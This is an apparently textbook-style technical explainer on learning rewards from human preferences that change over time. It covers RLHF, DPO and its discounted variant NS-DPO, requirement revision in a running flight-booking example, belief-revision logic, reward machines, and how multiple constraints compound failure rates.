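# Learning from human preferences that change and accumulate during interaction

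## Why a fixed reward fails when people change their minds

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what people want from their judgements, most often choices between two options. It is useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. The standard method treats what a person wants as fixed and each judgement as another measurement of it, but people add conditions halfway through a task, drop old ones, and come to like different things over months. A system that averages over these changes can end up pursuing something the person no longer wants or never wanted.

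An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step, such as a program that plays a game, a robot, or a language model that operates a web browser. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each action, usually a trained neural network in current systems. A *reward function* scores how good an action or outcome is for the person the agent serves. In classical reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error, the environment supplies the reward, such as points in a game. Where no such score exists, engineers train a *reward model*, a separate model that estimates the reward function from human judgements.

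### A flight to Boston

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes an example we will use throughout. A user asks an agent to find a flight from Los Angeles to Boston. After looking at the candidates, the user rules out overnight flights, but then decides to accept one if daytime flights cost over 150 dollars more. Later the user asks for nonstop flights only.

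A *requirement* is a separately checkable thing that the user wants of the result. A *revision* is a later instruction that adds, replaces or withdraws a requirement, or makes one conditional. The *active requirements* are those still in force at a given step. As an invented example of what revisions do, suppose the site lists three flights and the user wants the cheapest one that meets the other requirements.

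| Latest instruction | Flights that qualify | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flight | Overnight nonstop (\$180), daytime with one stop (\$220), daytime nonstop (\$390) | Overnight nonstop |
| No overnight flights | The two daytime flights | Daytime with one stop |
| Overnight is fine if daytime costs over \$150 more | The two daytime flights, since the gap is \$40 | Daytime with one stop |
| Nonstop only | Overnight nonstop and daytime nonstop, since the gap is now \$210 | Overnight nonstop |

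The overnight flight is the best choice at first, then stops being the best, and then an instruction that does not mention the time of day makes it the best again.

### How a program learns a reward from comparisons

Most methods that learn from comparisons rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every option a hidden score r, and it makes the chance that a person picks A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

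P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores are each chosen with probability one half. If one scores higher by 1, it is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, Lambert calls the formula for these probabilities "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

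Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model in this way and then trains a policy to score highly on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and used about an hour of this feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the team used to fine-tune the model. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and a policy on the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter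 model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that, under the same penalty, a reward function and its best policy π determine each other:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a normalising term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards. This leaves a loss on the policy itself. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the reward is only implicit in the ratio between the new policy and the old.

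### Where the fixed reward comes in

All three papers assume that one unchanging reward produced all the data. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly attribute preferences to "some latent reward model" and describe the data as a "static dataset of comparisons". In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward depends on an observation and an action but not on time, the recorded judgments are undated, and the reward model has to fit every comparison collected so far. The method allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, and it handles a change of mind the same way as an accidental key press.

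The loss used by Ouyang and colleagues also has no time index. They note that a team can repeat the procedure indefinitely, gathering comparisons on the newest policy and training a new reward model on them. This is probably the main way deployed systems keep up with changing preferences. But the repetition follows changes in the policy, and the loss does not give recent comparisons more weight than old ones.

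In the flight example, suppose the agent asks the user after each of the four instructions to choose between the overnight nonstop and the daytime flight with one stop, and the user picks each flight twice. With a single pair of options, the best-fitting scores make the predicted probability of choosing a flight equal to the share of times the user chose it. That share is one half, so the two flights get equal scores. The reward model therefore represents the user as indifferent between them, although the user preferred one of them at every step.

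More data does not necessarily fix this. Suppose a traveller chose daytime over overnight travel in 270 of 300 early comparisons, then changed their mind and chose it in only 20 of the next 100. The pooled share is 72.5%, which gives daytime a lead of about 0.97 in fitted reward, but the traveller's current preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.39 for overnight. The learned reward has the wrong sign, and its confidence comes from the number of old answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) describes the general case, in which a model that ignores time treats real changes in preference as label noise.

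A fixed reward assumes that people's preferences don't change, which the literature usually calls the static-preference assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds it across existing alignment practice, which models people with "a single, static reward function". It often comes with a second assumption, that everybody wants the same thing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines the two, saying that preferences must be stable and homogeneous enough for one global objective to represent them. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, a reward model for one person avoids averaging across people, but it may still become outdated when that person's preferences change.

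RLHF also treats a user's initial judgement as final. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF collects judgements at the moment of interaction, before users have experienced the result. A user who approves a cheap overnight flight on Monday may rate it differently after landing in Boston without having slept.

A fixed reward function can handle some of these cases, because a language model's reward takes the prompt as input and the prompt can hold the whole conversation. If all four flight instructions are in the prompt, the same function can score the overnight flight high after the first message and low after the second, because its input has changed. It can also represent the 150-dollar rule exactly if it takes fares as an input. That rule is a *situational preference*, which holds only in certain circumstances, so the person has not changed when fares move and the choice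 flips.

Assuming static preferences causes errors when the input omits what changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) make this explicit by writing the reward as R(x, r; u_t), where x is the context, r the response and u_t the user's state at conversation t. This *preference state* is everything about the person that determines their current reward function, and the agent cannot observe it directly. Carroll and colleagues use a similar variable that includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They also warn that giving it to the agent would not settle which of a person's successive preferences the agent should serve.

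### How much preferences move

Preferences may still change too rarely for this to matter. The best direct evidence about everyday preferences comes from a study that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, such as those about food, daily rhythms, risk and work style. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

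Of the 960 event reports, 470 concerned events that had happened or were under way and included all six ratings from both surveys. After 17.5% of these events (95% interval 13.2 to 21.9), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, a large change that is roughly the distance from mild dislike to clear liking. The ratings that moved this much shifted by 3.64 points on average. The researchers used the result to set how often simulated users change in their test of language models.

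The 17.5% depends heavily on the cut-off. If two to five of the six ratings still have to move, the share is 69.6% when a move of one point counts, 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. The rule also leaves out events that moved only one preference or all six. Participants chose both the event and the preferences it might affect, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a randomly chosen preference changes in any given two weeks.

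Ordinary rating noise is a more serious difficulty. People who rate the same thing twice often give different numbers, and Li and colleagues don't estimate how much of the movement comes from this. If each of the six ratings had an independent 13% chance of jumping three points by chance alone, about 17.5% of events would still qualify, with an average of about 2.2 moved ratings each. The study found 2.61, so the jumps cluster more than they would under independent noise. This may be because of the events or because a few raters were erratic. The delayed and cancelled events could serve as a rough control, since participants also rated those preferences twice, but the published estimate excludes them.

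The sample is also unrepresentative of users in general, though it resembles the people who supply preference data for a living. All but one of the 160 participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied the noise problem more directly in *Moral Change or Noise?*, by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. People changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

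Some of that is surely noise. But the team fitted a separate predictive model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Pure noise would produce the same disagreement regardless of the gap. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions, while others seemed to decide partly at random. Together, the two studies suggest that stated preferences change within weeks by enough to mislead a learner that pools them, though nobody yet knows how much of the change lasts.

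### Three timescales

Within a single task, preferences change over minutes, and the user usually announces the change, as in the flight request. The agent has to work out from the conversation which requirements still apply. The standard reward can represent the right answer if training has taught the model how a later instruction affects an earlier one.

Between conversations, preferences change over weeks or months, and people often don't announce the change. Li and colleagues describe a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. The Boston traveller might start a job with early meetings, stop tolerating overnight flights at any price, and next spring ask for a flight without mentioning the change. An assistant that had stored the 150-dollar rule would then act on a *superseded preference*, one the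 person has since replaced or dropped. This kind of change in the preferences behind a person's judgements, whether gradual or sudden, is called *preference drift*. It is harder to handle than an explicit revision because the agent has to infer that a preference has changed.

Son and colleagues list new information, social influence and changes in who answers the questions as causes of drift in datasets gathered over long periods. A company that replaces its annotators changes the preferences in its data even if no individual changes their mind. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) adds that models learn from a few thousand annotators at particular points in time and then serve billions of people whose needs keep changing. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis often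 carry timestamps. These can help track slow drift, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a rater's change of mind from fatigue.

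## How requirements are added, replaced and made conditional over a sequence of steps

When a user revises a request in words, as the Boston traveller does, an agent can in principle keep an exact account of what the user currently wants. The simplest account is a set. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, write a request as a finite set of requirements, G = {g1, g2, ..., gn}, and define three operations on it:

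- Add(g) gives G ∪ {g}, which is everything in G together with g.
- Delete(g) gives G − {g}, which is everything in G except g.
- Replace(g, g′) gives (G − {g}) ∪ {g′}, which swaps g for g′.

The order of these operations matters. A user who rules out overnight flights and then withdraws that rule no longer objects to them, but a user who says the same two things in reverse order does. An agent that retrieves the relevant messages without their order therefore cannot work out G. Replace also requires the agent to identify g. If someone booking a return trip says "make it Tuesday instead", the new value is clear, but it could replace either the outbound date or the return date.

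Representing requirements as a set works well for requests that break into parts that can be checked separately, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues restrict their work to such tasks. A request to make an essay warmer has no obvious parts to add or delete.

### Requirements that depend on what the agent finds

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, whose DynaRev test supplied the flight example, call its 150-dollar rule a conditional override. The rule does not fit any of the three operations because its effect depends on the fares. A conditional override replaces an active requirement only if a condition holds on the website. The condition may be a numerical threshold, such as a price difference, or the existence of something, such as a direct flight. The user states the condition, and the agent has to check whether it holds.

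One way to formalise this is for the agent to keep a record of the user's requirements and rules, and to work out what is in force, G, from that record and the current state of the world. An ordinary requirement in the record is always in G. A rule of the form "g, unless c, in which case g′" puts g in G when c is false and g′ when c is true. In the flight example, g is "no overnight flights", and g′ is empty because the rule only lifts a restriction. Here c is that the cheapest daytime flight costs over 150 dollars more than the cheapest overnight one, counting only flights that meet the other requirements.

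| Latest instruction | Change to the record | Fare gap | Active requirements G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flight | Start the record | Not relevant | Los Angeles to Boston, cheapest |
| No overnight flights | Add "no overnight" | Not relevant | Los Angeles to Boston, cheapest, no overnight |
| Overnight is fine if daytime costs over \$150 more | Make "no overnight" conditional | \$40 | Los Angeles to Boston, cheapest, no overnight |
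| Nonstop only | Add "nonstop" | \$210 | Los Angeles to Boston, cheapest, nonstop |

At the last step the user only adds a requirement, but a different one drops out of G. An agent that checked the condition only when the user stated it, and then stored "no overnight", would book the daytime nonstop at $390 instead of the overnight nonstop at $180. The agent has to store the conditional rule and check it again whenever the fares or the eligible flights change.

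Because this preference is situational, a fixed reward can represent it by treating an overnight flight as if it cost 150 dollars extra. After the third instruction, the overnight flight counts as 330 dollars and loses to the 220-dollar daytime flight with one stop. Once the user insists on nonstop flights, the overnight flight beats the 390-dollar alternative.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled this kind of change in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person's preferences conditional on a proposition become unconditional in Jeffrey's model once the person accepts the proposition as true. Here the proposition is that the fare gap exceeds 150 dollars. The person's valuation of fully described outcomes stays fixed in the model, so it cannot represent a change of taste.

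It may not cover the second instruction either, since the traveller rules out overnight flights only after looking at the candidates. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out that most models of rational action define all the possibilities in advance, whereas people's preferences can change when they discover a possibility they hadn't foreseen. The traveller may not have thought about overnight flights until one appeared at the top of the list.

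### When one change affects others

A revision can affect requirements that the user did not mention. In the simulated users that Li and colleagues built for HorizonBench, links run from dietary preferences to restaurant choices and from there to plans for going out. A life event that changes a user's preferences changes a connected group of two to five of them. In terms of G, one announcement may justify several replacements, although the user stated only one. The agent has to guess the rest, and should be less confident in these guesses than in an explicit instruction.

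A withdrawn requirement can also keep affecting an agent's plan through the conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose the agent settles on a daytime flight, which lands in Boston in the evening, and notes that the user needs a hotel that night. When the overnight flight becomes the best choice, the user will land the next morning and no longer needs the room, but deleting "no overnight" from G does not delete the hotel from the plan. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that an agent must also remove conclusions that depended on the old requirement, and their StateForge system records these separately from what the user said. Some of what the agent learned while following the old requirement is still true, such as the fares it found.

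Logicians have studied similar bookkeeping for beliefs since the 1980s. The dominant theory, AGM (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows logically from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on K. Expansion adds a belief p and its consequences. Contraction removes p, along with as little else as possible. Revision adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. The standard definition of revision first contracts by the negation of p and then expands by p:

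K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Replace has the same two steps as revision, but someone has to specify what to remove, whereas in revision this is derived from the contradiction. Add corresponds to expansion, and neither checks for consistency, so adding "overnight only" to a set that contains "no overnight" leaves the user with no acceptable flight.

Delete removes only the request the user withdraws, while contraction also removes whatever else implies it. Suppose the user has asked for no overnight flights and also for a flight that lands by 10 p.m. on the day it leaves. If the user withdraws the first request, Delete removes it, but the landing time still rules out every overnight flight. Contraction would have to remove the landing time too. The right result depends on whether the user has just stopped caring if a flight is overnight or wants to see some overnight flights, and an agent that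 can't tell should ask.

AGM treats every consequence of a belief as a separate belief. A variant that uses *belief bases* stores only the beliefs a person holds independently, so a derived belief disappears when the beliefs supporting it are removed. Belief bases are closer to what an agent needs. Suppose two agents both plan a daytime flight and a hotel that night. The first has recorded the hotel as a separate requirement, while the second has recorded that the user needs it only if the flight is a daytime one. If the user switches to a flight that isn't in the daytime, only the second agent cancels the hotel, because it recorded why the hotel was needed.

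The two approaches also differ when a person withdraws a requirement and then restores it. In AGM, removing a belief and adding it again brings back everything that was lost with it. This property, called Recovery, is the most debated assumption in the field. Suppose a user who wanted the 8 a.m. nonstop says that the flight need not be nonstop, and later asks for nonstop again. Under Recovery, the 8 a.m. flight becomes a requirement again. With a belief base, only "nonstop" returns, which seems the safer reading, since the user has not mentioned 8 a.m. again.

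### Why the reward depends on history

In reinforcement learning, a reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state. Standard algorithms rely on this property. Suppose the state is the web page that lists the three flights. Whether the agent should book the overnight flight depends on the instructions so far, but the page and the action are the same each time, so no reward that depends only on them can be correct after each of the four instructions.

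Making the state the pair (page, G) solves this. The same booking can then earn different rewards under different requirements, and the agent can score it without the rest of the conversation. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt also works, but G is a much shorter summary.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed a general version of this solution in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine consists of a finite set of internal states U, a starting state, a set of terminal states, and two rules. The first rule determines the next state from the current state and the events that have just occurred, and the second gives each state its own reward function.

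In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine begins in state u0 and moves to u1 when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 in u1 and nothing in u0. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that adding the machine's state to the agent's state makes the problem Markovian, so standard learning algorithms apply, and that a policy earns the same expected return in the original and Markovian versions.

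A reward machine for the flight request would have one state for each version of the request, with the user's messages and changes in the fare gap as the events. But the designer would have to list the possible versions in advance. Seven requirements that can each be on or off give 128 combinations, and real users can ask for things that nobody listed, so in practice an agent has to build G during the conversation.

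Reward machines are also limited to distinguishing between histories by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. A machine can count to five by having a state for each number, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Its rewards must be exact numbers, although *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the idea to random rewards, which probably better match inconsistent human ratings.

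The comparison with the coffee robot also leaves out that an agent has to interpret what a user means, whereas the robot can detect that it has picked up coffee. If the agent gets G wrong, it will pursue the wrong reward. Even a correct G does not predict the next revision, which may depend on which flights the user has just seen, so an agent that plans ahead needs to model these revisions as well.

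### Learning preferences over sequences of events

So far the user has stated the requirements. The problem becomes much harder if the agent has to learn them by asking which of two histories the person prefers. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) uses the example of a robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that it start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. Pollinating two types but starting with daisies or orchids is less good. The supervisor therefore prefers tulips then daisies to daisies then tulips. Both orders leave the same flowers pollinated, so a reward based only on the final state of the garden would score them equally.

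Rahmani and Fu represent such preferences with a finite automaton, similar to a reward machine, which reads a sequence of events and ends in a state with a rank. Two ranks can be incomparable. In the garden, the supervisor regards pollinating only tulips as incomparable with pollinating two types in the less favoured order. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this because its scores make any two options comparable.

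Many automata can fit the same set of comparisons. A large automaton can always fit them by storing every sequence in the data, but it would be little help in predicting preferences between new sequences, so the aim is to find a small one. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed automaton by running each sequence through it, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case.

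The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a small automaton that accepts one list of sequences and rejects another. That problem is already known to be NP-hard. The reduction turns it into a preference problem by making every sequence on the first list better than every sequence on the second, and all sequences on the same list equally good. Any fast method for the preference problem would therefore also solve the automaton problem quickly.

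This result concerns the worst case. Rahmani and Fu also give an algorithm that starts from a tree of the observed sequences and merges states. It recovers the smallest correct automaton if the data include a "characteristic sample", roughly the comparisons needed to keep different states apart. A person answering questions in no particular order may never supply such a sample. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) lets the learner choose its questions instead, but the learner must sometimes ask whether a whole proposed automaton is correct, which few people could answer about their own preferences. When users are willing to state their revisions, recording them avoids most of this difficulty.

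### Why more requirements make success less likely

An agent that knows G exactly must still satisfy every requirement in it. If it satisfies each of the n requirements independently with probability p, it satisfies all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Requirements | All satisfied, at 95% each | All satisfied, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 70% | 93% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |

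DynaRev's tasks have about seven requirements on average. To satisfy all seven 95% of the time, an agent would need to satisfy each one about 99.3% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and *Odds Law* (2026) gives bounds that hold without it. The chance that every part succeeds is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates and at most the success rate of the least reliable part. For seven requirements that are each met 95% of the time, the chance of meeting all seven is between 65%, if no two failures ever occur together, and 95%, if all failures occur on the same occasions.

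In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden word, and checked the results with programs. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that relies on that number.

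Each constraint also became harder to satisfy as more were added. The average success rate per constraint was roughly 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for k constraints, so each added constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time.

That 5.7% is far above 0.41⁸, which is less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over models and constraints with very different success rates. If half of the attempts had a 70% success rate per constraint and the other half 12%, the average would still be 41%, but about 2.9% of attempts would satisfy all eight. An average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular agent will satisfy a particular list.

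*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the same general pattern in ten older models, using the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. As instructions were added, the success rate for individual instructions stayed fairly high, but the rate for following all of them together fell steeply. The decline was regular enough that a simple statistical model fitted to results for up to nine instructions predicted the success rate for ten with an average error of three percentage points.

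Newer models will probably do better, and many of Vasileva's constraints are harder to follow than "nonstop only". Models had the most difficulty maintaining constraints that they have to track throughout an answer, such as using an exact number of words, but continued to find it easy to include a particular word. By analogy, a total budget for a trip may be harder to meet than a requirement for a nonstop flight, because every booking affects the total.

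Both studies gave models all their instructions at once. When users revise their instructions, an agent can also fail by getting G wrong. If it must apply three revisions correctly and then satisfy seven requirements, with an independent 95% chance of success at each, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time. But revisions don't always make the task harder. Withdrawing a requirement makes it easier, and the traveller's fourth instruction leaves G the same size.

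### What happens to work already done

The effects of revisions also build up through the agent's own actions, because each revision arrives after the agent has already done some work. Comparing the effort needed to finish the revised task from the current position with the effort needed to start afresh shows how useful that work still is. Reusable work reduces the effort left, as when the agent already has a list of fares and can filter it for nonstop flights. Wasted work, such as comparing hotels for an evening arrival that will no longer happen, makes no difference. Irreversible work removes options that would have been available at the start.

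Suppose the traveller has 300 dollars to spend and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for the 220-dollar daytime flight after the third instruction. If the traveller then asks for nonstop flights only, the remaining 80 dollars will not buy one. The agent followed every instruction correctly at the time and has a correct record of the new requirements, but it can no longer satisfy them.

An agent that restarts after every revision avoids relying on outdated work but also discards work that is still useful. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had an agent reset its browser at each revision, it took an average of 59.7 steps, up from 50.3, and satisfied fewer requirements. They measured correctness, responsiveness and the number of steps and tokens used, but not the damage done by actions that an agent cannot undo.

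An agent that expects revisions can do reversible work first and delay commitments such as buying a ticket, but fares can rise and seats can sell out in the meantime. If there is a 20% chance that the user will change their mind in a way that makes a $220 ticket useless, buying it now carries an expected loss of $44. Waiting is worthwhile if its expected cost is lower than that. Often the agent can simply ask the user whether they are ready to book.

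## Learning a reward from comparisons that go out of date

An agent can record the changes of preference that people state, but when people just start choosing differently, it has only a list of timestamped choices and must decide how much weight to give the older ones. Suppose an assistant has offered a traveller an early flight (A) and a late flight (B) 80 times. The traveller chose A the first 60 times and B the last 20. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses A's share of the choices, 60/80 = 0.75, as the probability that the traveller prefers A, so the assistant keeps recommending early flights.

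### Giving recent choices more weight

One remedy is to multiply each comparison's term in the loss by γ^age, where age is the number of comparisons made since and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The fitted probability that the traveller prefers A then equals A's share of the total weight. With γ = 0.95, the 20 choices of B weigh 12.83 in total and the 60 older choices of A weigh 6.84. The fitted probability falls to 6.84/19.67, or about 0.35, and the assistant switches to late flights.

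Discounting older comparisons makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 38, so the 80 discounted comparisons give about as much precision as 38 equally weighted ones. If the traveller's preference for A had held steady at 75%, the standard error of the estimate would be 7.0 percentage points, instead of 4.8 without discounting. Collecting more data doesn't restore the lost precision, because the effective sample size can never exceed (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 39 for this discount.

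| Discount γ | P(A preferred) after 60 A, 20 B | Effective comparisons | Choices of B before the fit favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.75 | 80 | 61 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 76 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 19 | 7 |

A single discount assumes that everything the learner models drifts at the same, roughly constant pace. After a sudden change, old choices influence the learner for too long. The 0.35 above is still far from zero, although the traveller has chosen B 20 times in a row. During a long stable period, the learner needlessly discards good evidence.

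It also matters whether age is counted in comparisons or in days. If it is counted in days and the traveller books nothing for a year, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the fitted probability stays the same even though the learner should be less sure of the preference.

### Windows and restarts

A sliding window keeps the latest w comparisons and drops the rest. This assumes that preferences usually stay the same for at least w comparisons. In the example, a window of 30 gives A a probability of 0.33, a window of 40 gives a tie, and any longer window still favours A. A window of 20 contains only choices of B, so the Bradley-Terry fit has no finite solution, because a larger gap between the two scores always fits slightly better. In practice the learner needs a penalty on large scores.

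A window of 38 has about the same effective size as the 0.95 discount but reacts more slowly at first, giving A a probability of 47% after the 20 choices of B. It does better later, because after 38 choices of B the window contains no choices of A, while the discounted fit still gives A a probability of 14%.

A third remedy is to look for changes in preferences and restart learning when one is found. This assumes that changes are abrupt and far enough apart for the learner to benefit from the stable periods between them. The learner uses all the data while preferences stay the same, but it must distinguish a change in preference from a mistaken answer.

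For example, suppose the traveller picks A 90% of the time and the learner restarts after two choices of B in a row. This causes about one false alarm per 100 comparisons on average. Requiring three in a row cuts this to about 0.1, and the learner still detects a complete reversal, to 90% for B, after about four comparisons on average. A milder change, to 60% for B, takes about nine. If the preference moves gradually, the data may never look different enough to trigger a restart. A false alarm also makes the learner discard everything it had learned.

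### Discounting in language models

Son and colleagues brought discounting to the fine-tuning of language models with non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). They start from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards depend on time:

P(a preferred to a′ | x, t) = sigmoid(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)).

The aim is a policy for the present, T. NS-DPO therefore does not try to estimate the reward at every earlier step. It fits the reward at T, and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. Substituting the policy for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

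Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) log sigmoid( β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x)) ),

where a is the response the person chose and a′ the one they rejected. The newest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1, and setting γ = 1 gives back DPO. In ordinary DPO, a comparison changes the model more if the model ranks the two responses wrongly. NS-DPO multiplies the size of that change by the discount.

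Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern of drift, but they limit its total. If θ\*ₜ denotes the parameters of the best policy at step t, the distances between successive values must add up to no more than a known budget B:

Σ ‖θ\*ₜ₊₁ − θ\*ₜ‖ ≤ B.

The whole budget can go on one jump or on many small steps. They then prove a bound on the policy's regret, meaning the expected reward it loses at time T compared with the best policy. With γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the regret is at most of order

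d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The error behind this bound has two parts. One comes from learning from limited data, and the other from tracking a target that moved while people were supplying the data.

For fixed preferences, standard methods achieve a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving it takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much for the NS-DPO bound. If preferences keep drifting as data accumulate, so that the budget B grows as fast as √n, the NS-DPO bound doesn't shrink at all.

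The proof covers log-linear policies, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising term. It assumes comparisons from every time step and a starting policy that produces sufficiently varied responses. A fully fine-tuned language model is not log-linear, so the theorem motivates using the method on such models but does not guarantee that it works.

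### How NS-DPO performed

The first experiment used a log-linear policy with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true preference stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO failed to learn the final preference. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of test comparisons correctly for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding-window version of DPO reached similar accuracy with a window of 33 steps, but needed more training steps. A window of 10 slowed training further, and windows long enough to include the rotation reduced accuracy.

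NS-DPO probably tolerated different discounts partly because of the experiment's design. Preferences were stable over the last third of the data, so any memory shorter than that should work. A discount of 0.97 gives the data a total weight of about 32 steps, almost exactly the length of the stable period, and accuracy began to fall at higher discounts. The range of good discounts would be narrower if people's preferences were still changing when training ended.

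Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on three datasets with artificial drift:

- In the first, answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from the views of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Writing the date into the prompt and training with ordinary DPO barely helped.
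- In the second, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain step and another labelled them afterwards.
- In the third, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 percentage points when the switch was gradual.

When preferences switched suddenly, NS-DPO's advantage over DPO reached about 20 points if the switch came late and changed most of the labels. If the labels change at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the data are current, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preference. A discount of 0.95 gives the current data about 65% of the weight, much as in the flight example. NS-DPO did about as well as DPO when the labels before and after the switch mostly agreed, or when nothing changed.

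None of these datasets recorded a person changing their mind. The researchers also knew when the changes happened, and in the third dataset they used the time of the sudden switch to set the discount. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a discount of 0.76, which leaves data from just before the switch with less than 1% of the weight of the newest data. The experiments show that discounting works when the discount is about right, but they give less evidence about how to find the right discount.

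### Variations since NS-DPO

Discounting has not become routine. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still lists changing preferences as an open problem that static DPO often fails to handle. Some later work changes other parts of the method. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the penalty for moving away from the reference model (the starting policy) limits how far the policy can drift but doesn't correct an outdated reward. The penalty may even hinder adaptation to new preferences if the reference model reflects what people used to want.

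*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) addresses this within a conversation, where the reference model's reliability changes from turn to turn. It varies the strength of the penalty and the weight of each comparison by turn. This changes the optimisation problem that DPO solves, so the justification for the method relies partly on experimental results.

Another option is to avoid retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes a model that infers the current reward from examples of choices in its prompt, so updating the reward only requires new examples. Choices alone may not determine the reward, but the paper proves that choices combined with response times can. Someone still has to decide which examples to put in the prompt, which is again the problem of choosing a window.

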